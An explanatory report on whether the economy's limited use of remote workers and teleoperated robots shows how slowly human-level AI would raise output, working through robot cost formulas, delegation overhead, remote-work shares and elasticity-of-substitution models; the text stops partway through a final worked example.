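# Teleoperated humans as a model for how quickly AI could affect the economy, and why forecasters disagree

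## What the argument says and where it comes from

Forecasters disagree about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) would change the economy once it could do the work that people do. An AI of human ability that runs in a data centre and has no body resembles a person working remotely, because both take in words, pictures and sound over a network and send back words, files and commands. The economy already hires remote workers, so what it does with them can indicate what it would do with the AI. This inference has no settled name. This report calls it "the stand-in argument" because the remote worker stands in for the machine.

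A human-level AI without a body can do what a capable person can do remotely, and little else. Employers and households can already hire remote workers, many of them cheaply, but they hire only a limited number, and most work still goes to people on site. So the first effects of such an AI may be limited too.

That conclusion covers only the early period, before good robots arrive or AI becomes much better than a person. It also depends on the often unstated premise that the economy hires few remote people because it has little use for them. The reason could instead be price, quality, or the difficulty of managing someone on another continent. A household that has no remote assistant because it has nothing for one to do will have no use for an AI assistant either, but a household that cannot afford the wages could use a cheaper AI.

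### Three arrangements

People, machines and distance can combine in several ways, and the phrase "teleoperated human" has come to cover more than one of them.

The most direct of the three comparisons is with a person working through a screen, because an AI that takes over that person's job uses the same files and messages. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* defines remote work as work that someone can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. Bookkeeping for a distant client and most programming qualify.

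A person can also operate a robot remotely, seeing through its cameras and moving its arms or wheels. This is called teleoperation. Here the comparison tests the robot, because the operator already has human intelligence. If the two together still can't clear a gutter or change a bed, the problem is the robot's body or the connection, and replacing the operator with an equally intelligent AI would not fix it.

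Finally, an AI without a robot can do physical work by instructing a person. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* treats this as the first stage of a rapid expansion of physical production, followed by fully autonomous robot factories and, later, nanotechnology. It argues that physical workers today produce much less than they could. Pay differences within and between countries suggest that some workers are far more productive than others, and good direction from an AI might close part of that gap.

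"Teleoperated human" can therefore mean a person who works through a remote link as an AI would, or a person whose hands an AI directs. The stand-in argument depends on the first meaning. Engineers also use "human teleoperation" for systems, not necessarily involving AI, in which a remote human expert guides a local person's hands through a mixed-reality headset, which overlays virtual images on the wearer's real surroundings.

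### AGI with a body and without one

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly every task a person can do. Authors disagree about whether this includes physical tasks, and the stand-in argument depends almost entirely on the answer. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, includes physical tasks performed through a robot. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, uses an equally demanding definition, in which AGI makes it feasible to perform all economically valuable work with computing power. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, requires only a system that can automate essentially all remote tasks.

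The argument barely applies under Cunningham's or Restrepo's definition of AGI, because the AI already has whatever body it needs, and a worker behind a screen is the wrong model for it. The argument applies fully only to AGI that is confined to remote tasks. Two forecasters can therefore agree about "AGI" and its effects while picturing different kinds of AI.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some authors set a stricter test, one version of which requires at least one of three outcomes: gross world product (the output of all countries together) exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30%, world energy consumption does the same, or fewer than a billion humans remain alive. Ted Sanders, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, commented on a forecast that used this test and estimated when developers would have enough computing power to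 train an AGI. Sanders argued that the forecast left out a step, because training an AGI does not by itself bring about any of the three outcomes, and the first AGI might well be very expensive to run.

### From the avatar economy to "Element 4"

The idea of having low-wage workers operate robots remotely is older than its use in AI forecasting. In MIT Technology Review's *The Avatar Economy* (2012), Matt Beane, then a doctoral student at MIT's Sloan School of Management, began with the example of a landscaper earning $8 an hour. No robot was intelligent enough for the job, because the terrain, tools and tasks change throughout the day. Beane suggested that a low-wage worker in another country could supply the intelligence by controlling the robot remotely.

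Beane thought the main technical obstacle was the connection between operator and robot. A link as good as being there would need 160 megabits per second, and in theory the operator should be within 1,800 miles of the robot, because the delay becomes confusing over longer distances. Neither limit seemed strict, since a $6,000 telepresence robot already ran on an ordinary 4G phone network, and the US military had a drone-control facility in Italy, 2,700 miles from Afghanistan. With remote operation, ten, a hundred or a thousand times as many workers might compete for the same job. Beane thought remote operation could begin on a mass scale within a decade, but warned that legal, political and social obstacles might be worse than the technical ones.

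Some of those obstacles would not apply to AI. An AI can run in a data centre near the robot, so it would avoid the delay that a Thai worker faces when operating a machine in Japan. To the extent that distance held the avatar economy back, its slow start is weak evidence of what AI could do with the same robots.

Beane's decade ended in July 2022. The following year, the comparison reappeared as an argument for caution in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and the same Ted Sanders. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, which had asked how likely AGI was by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks and perform them at roughly human cost or less.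 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and set "human cost" at $25 an hour, which must cover the computation, a share of the training and a robot body where the job needs one. They multiply the probabilities of ten necessary steps and get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

The chapter on robots, "Element 4", uses the stand-in argument to explain why they are needed at all. Suppose human-level AGI exists at $25 an hour, but only in the cloud, with no robot bodies that can move through unprepared places and handle objects as people do. The two authors think its impact might well be "pretty limited". It would take over some driving of heavy machinery, but otherwise mostly jobs that are wholly electronic and pay more than $25 an hour. About 90% of the world's workers earn less than that, so few jobs meet both conditions, although the authors admit that their own jobs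 and those of most of their readers do.

They also don't expect such an AI to create much new demand, even though a phone that worked as a tireless personal assistant sounds like a great change in daily life. Human assistants already offer this service for $25 an hour or less, and can run physical errands too, but most people "can't afford to hire them or otherwise don't".

The 90% figure is a share of workers, and the best-paid tenth by definition earns more than a tenth of all wages, so the exposed part of the economy is larger than the figure implies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose a deliberately high price of $25 an hour so that an expensive AGI could still count as transformative and nobody could accuse them of winning on a technicality about cost. But in "Element 4" the same price makes AI without a body more expensive than 90% of workers, and so makes it look much less useful than it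 would at $2 an hour.

The remark about assistants has a similar weakness, because it combines two explanations, "can't afford" and "otherwise don't", and a lower price removes only the first. Experience since then favours the first, at least for everyday use. Epoch AI describes intelligent virtual assistants as already "at our fingertips", and the people who use them pay a small subscription or nothing. Many of them would clearly never have hired a human assistant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were reasoning about AI at $25 an hour, so the problem with the prediction is mostly the price it assumed. Wide use also doesn't imply a large effect on output, which was the subject of their contest.

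They also didn't think AI would be unimportant. Sanders later agreed in a comment that AI would probably bring immense economic value well before it met the contest's definition.

### What the robots would have to cost

"Element 4" also works out what would lift the limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allot $15 of the hourly $25 to computation and $10 to the robot's body. They assume that a robot lasts 20,000 working hours, which is between the life of a long-haul truck (about 12,000) and that of a computer-controlled milling machine (about 30,000). At $10 an hour, that allows up to $200,000 for the body, which was within the range of informed opinion in 2023. Boston Dynamics sold its four-legged Spot for $75,000, and from that price Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that its humanoid, Atlas, might cost about $200,000. Tesla was talking about $20,000 for its own humanoid.

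The harder part was building enough robots. Suppose AGI did the work of a tenth of the world's workers, or 500 million people at 2,000 hours a year, and four fifths of that work needed a body. Robots would then have to work 800 billion hours a year. If each robot lasted 20,000 hours, manufacturers would have to build 40 million of them every year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still think suitable robots will probably arrive by 2043, and put the chance at 60%.

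### The dollar-an-hour robot driver

The best-known version of the robot argument comes from the online discussion of the essay. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), objected that whether an AI needs "cheap, quality robots" depends on how good the AI is. A powerful AI could manage with existing robots, a weak one would need a body far more capable than a human's, and one in between could manage with humanoids costing millions of dollars each.

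Sanders replied that existing robots could not do most human jobs even if human-level AGI arrived that day. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, need little maintenance, sense a great deal and use very little energy. As evidence, Sanders pointed to the rarity of teleoperated robots. Plenty of intelligent people around the world would gladly operate one for $1 an hour, but nobody was employing them.

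Christiano conceded the narrow point. The claim about existing robots had concerned AI more competent than a person. Human-level AGI was the intermediate case, and Christiano had assumed that it would need cheap human-like bodies, which seems inconsistent with the millions of dollars. Christiano thought the subject was mostly a digression, and that it mattered more whether AI could automate research and development, which might make everything else, including robots, arrive sooner. Christiano also preferred to ask when AI would have the economic impact of a simulated human at a given price, which is close to the stand-in comparison with the price left open.

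Sanders gave no source for the dollar an hour, but the argument still holds if the true figure is three or four. The comparison is better designed than the one about assistants, because it holds the mind constant and varies only the body. But it may show less than it seems to. By the essay's own estimate, the body alone costs $10 an hour, so even with a free driver the robot would cost more than Beane's $8 landscaper. This is a rough comparison, since the wage is from 2012 and the robot is from 2023. At Tesla's hoped-for price of $20,000, the body would cost $1 an hour, and the robot and driver together would cost $2. Expensive bodies would therefore be enough to explain why teleoperated robots were rare in 2023, and that rarity would no longer be a reason for pessimism once bodies became cheap.

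*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* draws nearly the opposite lesson from people operating robots remotely. Developers now train AI on recordings of people steering robot arms through a task many times. These recordings also show what the arms can physically do with a capable mind controlling them, and they cover a wide range of household and tabletop jobs, though few that involve tools or much force. The post argues that because people can operate machines from a distance, an AI that can do all remote work should be able to learn to operate them too. It also puts the share of work that needs hands lower than "Element 4" does, where Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that four fifths of the work would need robots. In the post's hypothetical economy devoted to heavy industry, 33% of tasks require movement and manual dexterity, and more than half either disappear or suit a remote worker. The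 figures are not strictly comparable, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a round number for the whole world, while the post's figure comes from an imagined economy with hardly any consumer services.

Both readings can be true. Robots may be physically able to do a task but cost too much, or work too slowly, for anyone to pay for it. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy Lee, takes up the same dispute later, when manufacturers were making perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. By then the dispute had narrowed to how many robots a self-sufficient AI would need and whether the robots' thumbs and sense of touch were good enough.

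### The argument without robots

The simplest version of the argument leaves out robots. Cunningham, who works on the economics of AI, used to argue at OpenAI that the demand for online labour gives an estimate of what artificial labour is worth, and that this demand "doesn't seem enormous". Firms send some activities to workers overseas, but these make up only a small share of the economy. Cunningham therefore doubted that output would explode if the price of online labour fell to zero, but has since given up the argument.

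Cunningham now thinks the comparison uses the wrong workers. The labour firms buy cheaply online differs in quality from that of their own staff, and many people who could do their jobs over the internet are highly paid. Demand for remote labour looks small if AI is compared with freelancers hired by the hour from abroad, but firms already buy a great deal of it, at high prices, from engineers and lawyers who work from home. An AI as good as those engineers would not be limited to the freelancers' share of the market. It might have to start there, though, if the engineers are valuable because of their years inside the firm and their colleagues' trust, which a new AI would lack.

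## What a remote person can and cannot tell us about AI

An AI would remove some of the reasons employers don't use more remote workers, such as the wage, but would leave others, such as the price of a robot. A robot with a remote driver is the easiest case to work through, because a short formula separates these costs.

### The hourly cost of a teleoperated robot

Suppose a company considers replacing a worker on site with a robot and a remote operator. To get as much done as the worker does in an hour, it would pay

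h = (P/L + m + w/k) / q

P is the price of the robot and L is the number of hours it works before it wears out, so P/L is the hourly cost of the robot itself. Upkeep and the network connection cost m an hour. The operator earns w an hour and runs k robots at once, so the hourly labour cost per robot is w/k. The last term, q, is the robot's output relative to that of the worker on site. At q = 0.5, the robot needs two hours to do what the worker does in one, and the company pays for both hours.

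Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed in 2023 that a robot would cost $200,000 and work for 20,000 hours, which comes to $10 an hour. One operator per robot at $3 an hour brings the total to $13, assuming the robot needs no upkeep and is as productive as a person. If the robot gets only 40% as much done, the work a person does in an hour costs $32.50, compared with the $25 they count as human cost.

If a free AI replaces the operator and drives exactly as fast and as well, the company saves $3 for every hour the robot runs, or $7.50 for each hour of the worker's output. The cost of that output falls from $32.50 to $25, which only matches the cost of the worker. At the same speed and skill, the company can save at most w/k per robot hour, or w/(kq) per hour of the worker's output, because the AI removes only the operator's wage. A company that has turned down the robot with a cheap operator may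 therefore also turn it down with a free AI.

If a worker costs $25 an hour, the robot with a $3-an-hour operator pays off once q exceeds 0.52, and the robot with a free AI pays off once q exceeds 0.40. Replacing the operator with a free AI therefore changes the decision only for robots with q between 0.40 and 0.52. That range narrows if one operator can run several robots. MIT Technology Review raised the prospect of one driver supervising 50 mostly autonomous taxis, and at $3 an hour that driver would cost six cents per taxi per hour.

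Cost of matching one hour of an on-site worker's output, with one operator per robot and no upkeep:

| Operator | Relative output (q) | $200,000 robot | $20,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at $3 an hour | 1.0 | $13.00 | $4.00 |
| Person at $3 an hour | 0.4 | $32.50 | $10.00 |
| Free AI | 0.4 | $25.00 | $2.50 |
| Free AI | 0.8 | $12.50 | $1.25 |
| AI at $15 an hour | 1.0 | $25.00 | $16.00 |
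| AI at $15 an hour | 0.4 | $62.50 | $40.00 |

With a $20,000 robot, the operator's wage is three quarters of the cost, so removing it lets the robot compete for much more work. To compete with an $8-an-hour landscaper, the robot needs a q above 0.5 if a person drives it, but only above 0.125 if a free AI does. The robot's working life matters as much as its price. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that tractors, a mature technology, last only 4,000 to 10,000 hours, and that versatile robots may wear out sooner. If the $200,000 robot lasted 5,000 hours, its body alone would cost $40 an hour.

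An AI that drove the robot more skilfully than a person could save more through that skill than by eliminating the driver's wages. If it got twice as much work out of the robot, it would halve the whole cost of each task, including the cost of the body. It is hard to tell from teleoperated robots how large that gain might be, because a low q can come from the machine or from the driver. Clumsy grippers would slow an AI just as much as a person, but video delay might not, since the AI could run close to the robot.

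AI could also cost more than a remote human operator. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allot $15 an hour to computation, five times the operator's $3 hourly wage. At equal skill, their AGI robot would cost $25 an hour and the teleoperated one $13, so the AI would have to do almost twice as much work with the same body to be as cost-effective. At that price, the rarity of teleoperated robots is even stronger evidence against early AI robots than Sanders claimed.

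### A helper who works for free

Office work needs no robot, but handing over a task takes time, and cheaper labour does not reduce that time. Suppose a manager's time is worth $60 an hour, and a task would take the manager an hour. Explaining it to someone else takes 20 minutes and checking the result takes 25, which uses $45 of the manager's time. The manager gains only if the helper charges less than $15 for the task. If explaining and checking took 70 minutes, the manager would lose even with a free helper.

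In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks people who can't find a use for AI whether they could hand the task to a human who worked for free. If they couldn't, the obstacle is not the AI's lack of intelligence, because a person would fail at the same point. Gwern suggests that anyone who struggles to spend $1,000 a month usefully on AI should try spending it on a remote assistant instead. Even that takes preparation, and some companies that supply assistants require clients to fill in forms, including personality surveys, and take a short course on how to use an assistant before they get one.

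This is the best support for the stand-in argument in office work, because explaining and checking take about as long with a human helper as with an AI. But the test explains why people have little use for AI in the way they work now, and they could work differently. Gwern also gives an example of this, a short essay on why cats bite during petting, which was worth perhaps $100 to Gwern. The language models of the time, including Claude 3.5 and o1-preview, contributed less than 5% of that value. Gwern thought they could probably have written the whole essay if they had been able to search Gwern's notes and earlier essays, imitate the style and edit the website's files. Gwern would have paid $100 for a draft produced that way from a one-sentence idea, perhaps ten times a month, but was actually spending about $50 a month on AI.

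The same models were worth $50 or $1,000 a month to one customer, depending on how the customer arranged the work. A remote assistant could not have revealed the higher figure, because no person could memorise everything Gwern had written. The answer to the free-helper test would have been "no" for a task that a well-connected AI could do.

Rearranging a whole company is much slower. Gwern points out that steam power, the internet and remote working all took a long time to have massive effects, because people had organised their work around what came before and some had reasons to sabotage the change. New firms often had to replace the old ones. By this account, companies have few gaps that an AI would fit, because a company with many such gaps would have failed when it could hire only people.

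Counting assistants can also miss the largest effect, because an AI may be of little use as a helper until it can do a person's whole job. A manager who needs 70 minutes to explain and check a one-hour task won't delegate it, but the employer might give the manager's whole job to an AI, and then nobody would have to explain the task.

AI may also change how much people use human helpers. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) argues that AI agents acting for a person could greatly reduce transaction costs, such as the effort of finding someone to deal with and negotiating terms. If a client's AI could find and instruct a freelancer, the client might hire more freelancers. Even the demand for remote people would then be higher in future than their present use suggests.

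### Trust and knowledge of the employer

A bad experience with a cheap remote worker can look like a lack of demand. *Assistants Can't Be Outsourced* (Appel, 2013) recounts how the technology journalist Farhad Manjoo hired a personal assistant in India through a company called TasksEveryDay. The assistants were "pretty terrible", but Manjoo thought that even flawless ones would have fallen short, because a useful assistant has to understand the employer's life and work and be someone to confide in. Manjoo could not build that kind of relationship by email with a person who wrote in stock business phrases and worked under security cameras meant to prevent theft. Manjoo concluded that a local assistant would cost a lot more but would be worth it.

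Manjoo wanted an assistant and would have paid more for a better one, so the failed trial is evidence about cheap remote assistants but only weak evidence of how much people would use good ones. An AI assistant also starts out knowing nothing about its employer, and its prose can be just as stiff. With permission, though, it could read years of messages and calendars in minutes, unlike a new human assistant. At first, the human comparison is fair on this point, or even overstates the AI's usefulness. Once the AI has the records and can keep what it learns, the comparison understates its usefulness.

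MIT Technology Review asked how work would change if a different remote worker controlled a gardening robot every day. None of those workers would know the garden well. An AI could keep notes from one visit to the next, but it could not easily record what the regular gardener knows and has never written down.

Law and liability could bias the comparison in either direction. RethinkX, a technology research group, asks whether a foreign operator who supports a small fleet of vehicles, or walks around someone's home in a robot body, would need a work visa. An AI needs no visa, so visa rules may keep foreign operators out of jobs that an AI could take. RethinkX also warns of new opportunities for espionage, and that worry would remain if a foreign company ran the AI. In the other direction, an employer can dismiss or sue a careless operator but not an AI, so someone else has to accept responsibility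 for the AI's mistakes. Where the law requires a named and licensed person, a remote human may be able to do work that an equally capable AI is not allowed to do.

Distance adds a delay to teleoperation that an AI near the robot would avoid. This delay makes teleoperation look worse than AI control, but it has almost no effect on work that consists of documents and messages.

### Numbers, copies and speed

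The number of AI workers matters little to a household that wants one assistant, because the household can already find one, but it matters to the economy as a whole. Employers can hire only as many remote people as exist, while manufacturers can keep building chips. Epoch AI considers what would happen if the number of remote workers grew 100- to 1,000-fold, which might mean tens of billions of digital workers. It assumes that each needs 10^14 calculations a second, so ten billion would need the equivalent of about 250 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips running at full efficiency.

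The near-term estimates are smaller. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, started from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits AI chip production. They found that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range for the most capable models as 33 million to 171 million agents at once.

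If those agents worked day and night, they would work between 0.3 trillion and 1.5 trillion hours a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the world's workers put in about 10 trillion, so the agents' hours would equal 3% to 15% of the human total. The capacity to run agents is also growing faster than any pool of human freelancers can. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that this capacity grew much faster than computing power, which rose 2.6 times.

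However, the number of hours AI can work doesn't measure how much useful work it does. Epoch AI earlier estimated the number of OpenAI's potential digital workers by dividing the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that the company's models could process in a day by the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. This estimate applies only to tasks that AI can already do. A large workforce also has to divide its work and combine the results, which Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues could limit research progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Today's remote workforce therefore understates AI's aggregate effect, though by less than one would expect from the number of agents.

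For some employers, being able to copy a particular worker matters more than having many workers. A company can hire a brilliant remote engineer only once, but it could run a thousand copies of an equally good AI. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a hypothetical Google with a million AI equivalents of its star engineers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, including their judgement and unwritten knowledge. The company could spend far more on training such an AI than on training any employee, because it would spread the cost over all the copies. It could also copy a whole team that works well together. Hiring would be less risky too, since a trial of one copy would show what to expect from the rest, whereas one good freelancer is a poor guide to the next. However, every copy may make the same mistake.

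People may have an advantage in learning on the job. A remote operator who meets an unfamiliar machine can experiment with it and ask questions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 40% chance that developers would find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans by 2043, assuming they already had the right basic algorithms. They reasoned that people learn many skills over years, by acting and seeing what happens, and that demonstrations are no substitute. Where each site or client is different, forecasters who use a remote human as their model could overestimate an AI that learns slowly.

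The AI mostly has the advantage in speed. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that people need sleep and breaks, and that they split long jobs between several workers, which requires separating out the context each worker needs. An AI that keeps going could avoid many of these handovers, so a team of remote people is a poor model for how quickly it would finish a long analysis. The advantage is smaller in physical work, because an AI that plans movements sooner still can't make concrete set faster or push a motor beyond its limits.

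### What demand for online labour measures

Cunningham's former argument relied on the modest demand for online labour. The differences between AI and online freelancers that matter most for this argument are price and expertise. Even if AI were no better than the freelancers, we could infer the value of AI labour from the demand for their work only if that demand hardly changed with price.

Suppose firms spend 1% of economic output on online labour and its price falls by 90%. If they keep buying the same amount, they save 0.9% of output. But if demand has a price elasticity of 2, meaning that purchases rise by about 2% for every 1% cut in price, firms would buy a hundred times as much. They would then gain about 9% of output, by a simple calculation that holds the rest of the economy fixed. Present spending is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how demand behaves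 at prices far below those that human workers accept.

AI is already moving into that range. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that the most exposed firms replaced each dollar of labour from online marketplaces with about three cents of AI spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that cost $25 an hour would cost about $2 an hour after one year and 15 cents after two. Offshore wages have never fallen so fast, so experience with offshoring gives little idea of how firms would respond.

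Cunningham, who now works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, later gave a reply based on expertise instead, since many people already do well-paid jobs over the internet. Epoch AI cites the economists Dingel and Neiman, who found that Americans could do 37% of jobs entirely from home, and that these account for about 46% of all wages. Compared with that market, the freelance platforms look like a very small sample of remote work.

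The reply succeeds by definition for the AI that Cunningham has in mind, which can do everything any person can do. It is less secure for an AI that is better than a typical freelancer but worse than an experienced employee. Firms might buy a lot of this labour because it is cheap, or very little because someone senior has to check it all. Cunningham's growth arithmetic also depends on the reply, because it treats each additional AI as a perfect substitute for a worker. AIs that only matched the freelancers would add much less.

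### When the comparison sets a bound

Employers' current use of remote people is a lower bound on their eventual use of AI if the AI does everything a remote person does at least as well, costs no more even with supervision, and is acceptable to customers and the law. Employers who now hire remote people could then switch without loss, and some who hire nobody might start using AI. The bound doesn't show how soon this would happen.

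An upper bound is much harder to establish, because either the AI must have no advantage in price, speed or skill that would change the employer's decision, or the obstacle must be one that AI doesn't remove. The expensive robot comes close. If its driver already costs almost nothing and its body is what keeps its output low, an AI of equal skill can't help much. Someone who has nothing to delegate, even to a free helper, is a similar case, but only until they reorganise their work or an AI can take over the whole job.

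Usually the AI is better than a remote person in some respects and worse in others, so the comparison gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. With the $200,000 robot, a free AI driver is cheaper per unit of work than a $3 operator only if it gets at least 77% as much work out of the machine. In an office, the equivalent question is whether the AI's lower price makes up for the extra time colleagues spend explaining tasks and checking its work. We can't tell from the number of remote workers a firm employs today, but we could learn it from a trial that measured the colleagues' time as well as the AI's output.

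## Economic models of unlimited remote labour

A trial in one firm can show whether an AI worker is worth having there, but not what would happen if every firm had as many AI workers as it wanted, because firms would then compete for whatever the AI couldn't supply, such as electricians, nurses and lorry drivers. Economists study this with models of the whole economy, in which AI that can do remote work is a huge increase in the supply of remote labour. The result depends mostly on how much of the economy that labour covers and how well it can replace people who work on site.

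### How much work is remote work

The best-known estimate comes from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, sorted nearly 1,000 US occupations using surveys of working conditions. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, most of its workers said they were outdoors every day, or if the average worker used email less than once a month. They classified 37% of jobs as possible to do at home, and these jobs account for the 46% of wages mentioned earlier. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, they regard the 37% as an upper bound on the share of jobs that people could plausibly do entirely from home.

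In a study for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett counted tasks instead of jobs, because an AI can take over part of a job. He had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o label every task in the US government's occupation database as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. The model labelled 34% of tasks as remote.

The two figures are close, but Dingel and Neiman's is for whole jobs and Barnett's is for tasks. In Barnett's data, the five most important tasks can all be done remotely in only 13% of occupations, and the top three in just 18%. Barnett suspects that Dingel and Neiman's figure for whole jobs is higher because the pandemic lowered people's standards for what counted as doing a job from home. Whatever the reason, a lot of the work that can be done remotely is part of jobs that also need someone on site. A hospital can't easily hire a person abroad for the third of each nurse's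 day that goes on records, but an AI could do the records for every nurse. Counting today's remote workers leaves out almost all of this work.

Neither figure measures how much output would change. In their CEPR summary, *How many jobs can be done at home?*, Dingel and Neiman caution that there are probably important complementarities between jobs that can be done at home and jobs that can't. For example, an architect working from home adds little output if nobody is working on the building site.

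### The elasticity of substitution

Economists describe such dependence with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose remote labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to on-site labour. If σ is 0.5, firms use about 0.5% more of it relative to on-site labour, so its share of their spending falls. If σ is 10, they use about 10% more, and its share rises.

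Barnett gives a historical example of each kind. Farming became vastly more productive and shrank to 1% or 2% of the US economy. Powered looms made textiles much cheaper to produce, but the textile industry grew in importance in industrial Britain.

Barnett's model uses a standard formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

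Y is output, R is remote labour, N is all other labour, A is the general level of productivity, and α is the share of remote labour at the start. The formula assumes that σ stays constant however much remote labour there is.

Set R, N and A to 1 and α to Barnett's 0.34, so that output also starts at 1. In Barnett's cautious case σ is 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1 and simplifies the formula to

Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

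Multiplying remote labour by 100 shrinks the first term from 0.34 to 0.0034. If N stays at 1, output rises to 1.51, and no further increase in R can push it above 1/0.66, or about 1.52. The number of people who can build, carry and nurse then limits output, however much software, accounting and design remote workers supply.

AI would also free some people to do that work. Barnett assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs. They make up 0.17 of the workforce and add 26% to the 0.66 already in those jobs, so N becomes 1.26 and output reaches about 1.9 times its starting level, which Barnett describes as a doubling. Nearly half of the gain comes from people changing jobs. The assumption may be too generous, since a displaced programmer won't immediately be as good an electrician as the existing ones. *GATE* (2025), a larger model of AI automation that Epoch AI also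 built, covers the two extremes, where displaced workers either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce. In the simple formula, those extremes give output ceilings of 2.3 and 1.52 times the starting level.

With σ at 10, the same hundredfold increase multiplies output by 31, and a thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 300. Barnett thinks this case is more likely, but claims only that the economy would grow more than tenfold.

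Output relative to the start, with a remote share of 0.34:

| σ | R × 100, nobody moves | R × 100, half move | R × 1,000, half move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 26 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 31 | 31 | 300 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, and the last two columns show no visible difference in output although their quantities of remote labour differ tenfold. Above 1, there is no ceiling, because the formula no longer requires any on-site labour. With σ at 10 and a hundred times today's remote labour, output would be 30 times today's even if on-site labour, N, were zero and nobody grew food or mended roads. An elasticity of 10 might describe firms replacing a few more on-site workers with remote ones, but it can't describe a hundredfold increase in remote labour unless that labour also has robots.

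The result also depends on the share of work that can be done remotely. Barnett's 34% weights all tasks equally, although remote work pays better than average. Using Dingel and Neiman's 46% of wages instead raises the ceiling in the cautious case from 1.52 to 1.85 if nobody changes jobs.

Even the cautious case would be a big change if it came quickly. A doubling over ten years means growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise over the same period means more than 25%. But the formula doesn't include how long it would take to employ a hundred times as many remote workers, so someone who accepts both the stand-in argument and the whole calculation could still expect little to happen in the first few years.

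### The pandemic as a test

Barnett infers the high elasticity mainly from the pandemic. In 2020, roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work. If remote work were a poor substitute for on-site work, output should have collapsed. US GDP fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and Barnett thinks millions of people leaving the workforce may explain most of the drop. Fitting the CES formula to US data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, though Barnett advises taking this with "a huge grain of salt".

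Other studies also found that working at home was a fairly good substitute for going to work. Eberly, Haskel and Mizen estimated that output fell by about 13% in the OECD countries with suitable data, and would have fallen by about 23% if people had been able to produce only at their workplaces. They put the elasticity of substitution between home and workplace tasks above 1. *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and Its Consequences* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory, 2021) estimated an elasticity of about 5 between home and office work. However, the version published in 2024 models the two as complements, so the number is far from settled.

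The larger problem is that these elasticities measure how easily people can do the same job in a different place, while the question about AI is how easily one kind of job can substitute for another. An accountant who began working from home in March 2020 produced much the same accounts as before, and the country had no more accounting per bricklayer than it had in February. The fitted formula counts that accountant as a unit of labour that moved from N to R. Because output hardly changed, R appears to replace N easily. But the move to home working didn't show whether more accountants could make up for missing bricklayers, as they would have to if remote labour increased a hundredfold.

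Barnett considers a similar explanation, that a large share of all work could always have been remote and was done on site only because that was slightly more productive. Barnett argues that the distinction matters little, since a larger remote share also means a larger gain from AI. That gain would still be far less than tenfold. With σ at 0.5 and nobody changing jobs, the maximum growth factor is 1 divided by the on-site share, so a tenfold rise would need 90% of the economy to be remote work.

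There are other reasons to distrust the pandemic figure, most of which suggest that it overstates σ. The work that moved online was the work best suited to it, so its success is weak evidence about the rest. Governments also spent heavily to keep incomes and demand up. Barnett adds that official statistics may have missed a fall in quality, for instance when doctors saw patients by video. Estimates of the size of the shift also differ, with AEI, a think tank in Washington, finding that working from home tripled between 2019 and 2020 and the research group WFH Research reporting an eightfold rise.

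Before the pandemic, just over 5% of Americans worked from home, according to census figures that Chicago Booth cites, although up to 37% had jobs that would have allowed it. Anyone judging by how little employers used home working in 2019 would have badly underestimated its usefulness. This counts against the stand-in argument, which also infers usefulness from use. But it is limited evidence, because the people who went home in 2020 were existing staff who already knew the firm and had its trust.

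### When a high elasticity doesn't last

Even if the pandemic estimate is right for changes as large as those seen so far, it could be wrong for much larger ones, because firms make the easy replacements first.

In a simple example, an economy produces only online courses and classroom courses, which students consider equally good. An online course takes three hours of remote work and one hour of on-site work, while a classroom course takes one hour of remote work and three hours on site. With 40 remote hours and 60 on-site hours available, the economy can produce 7.5 online courses and 17.5 classroom courses, or 25 in total.

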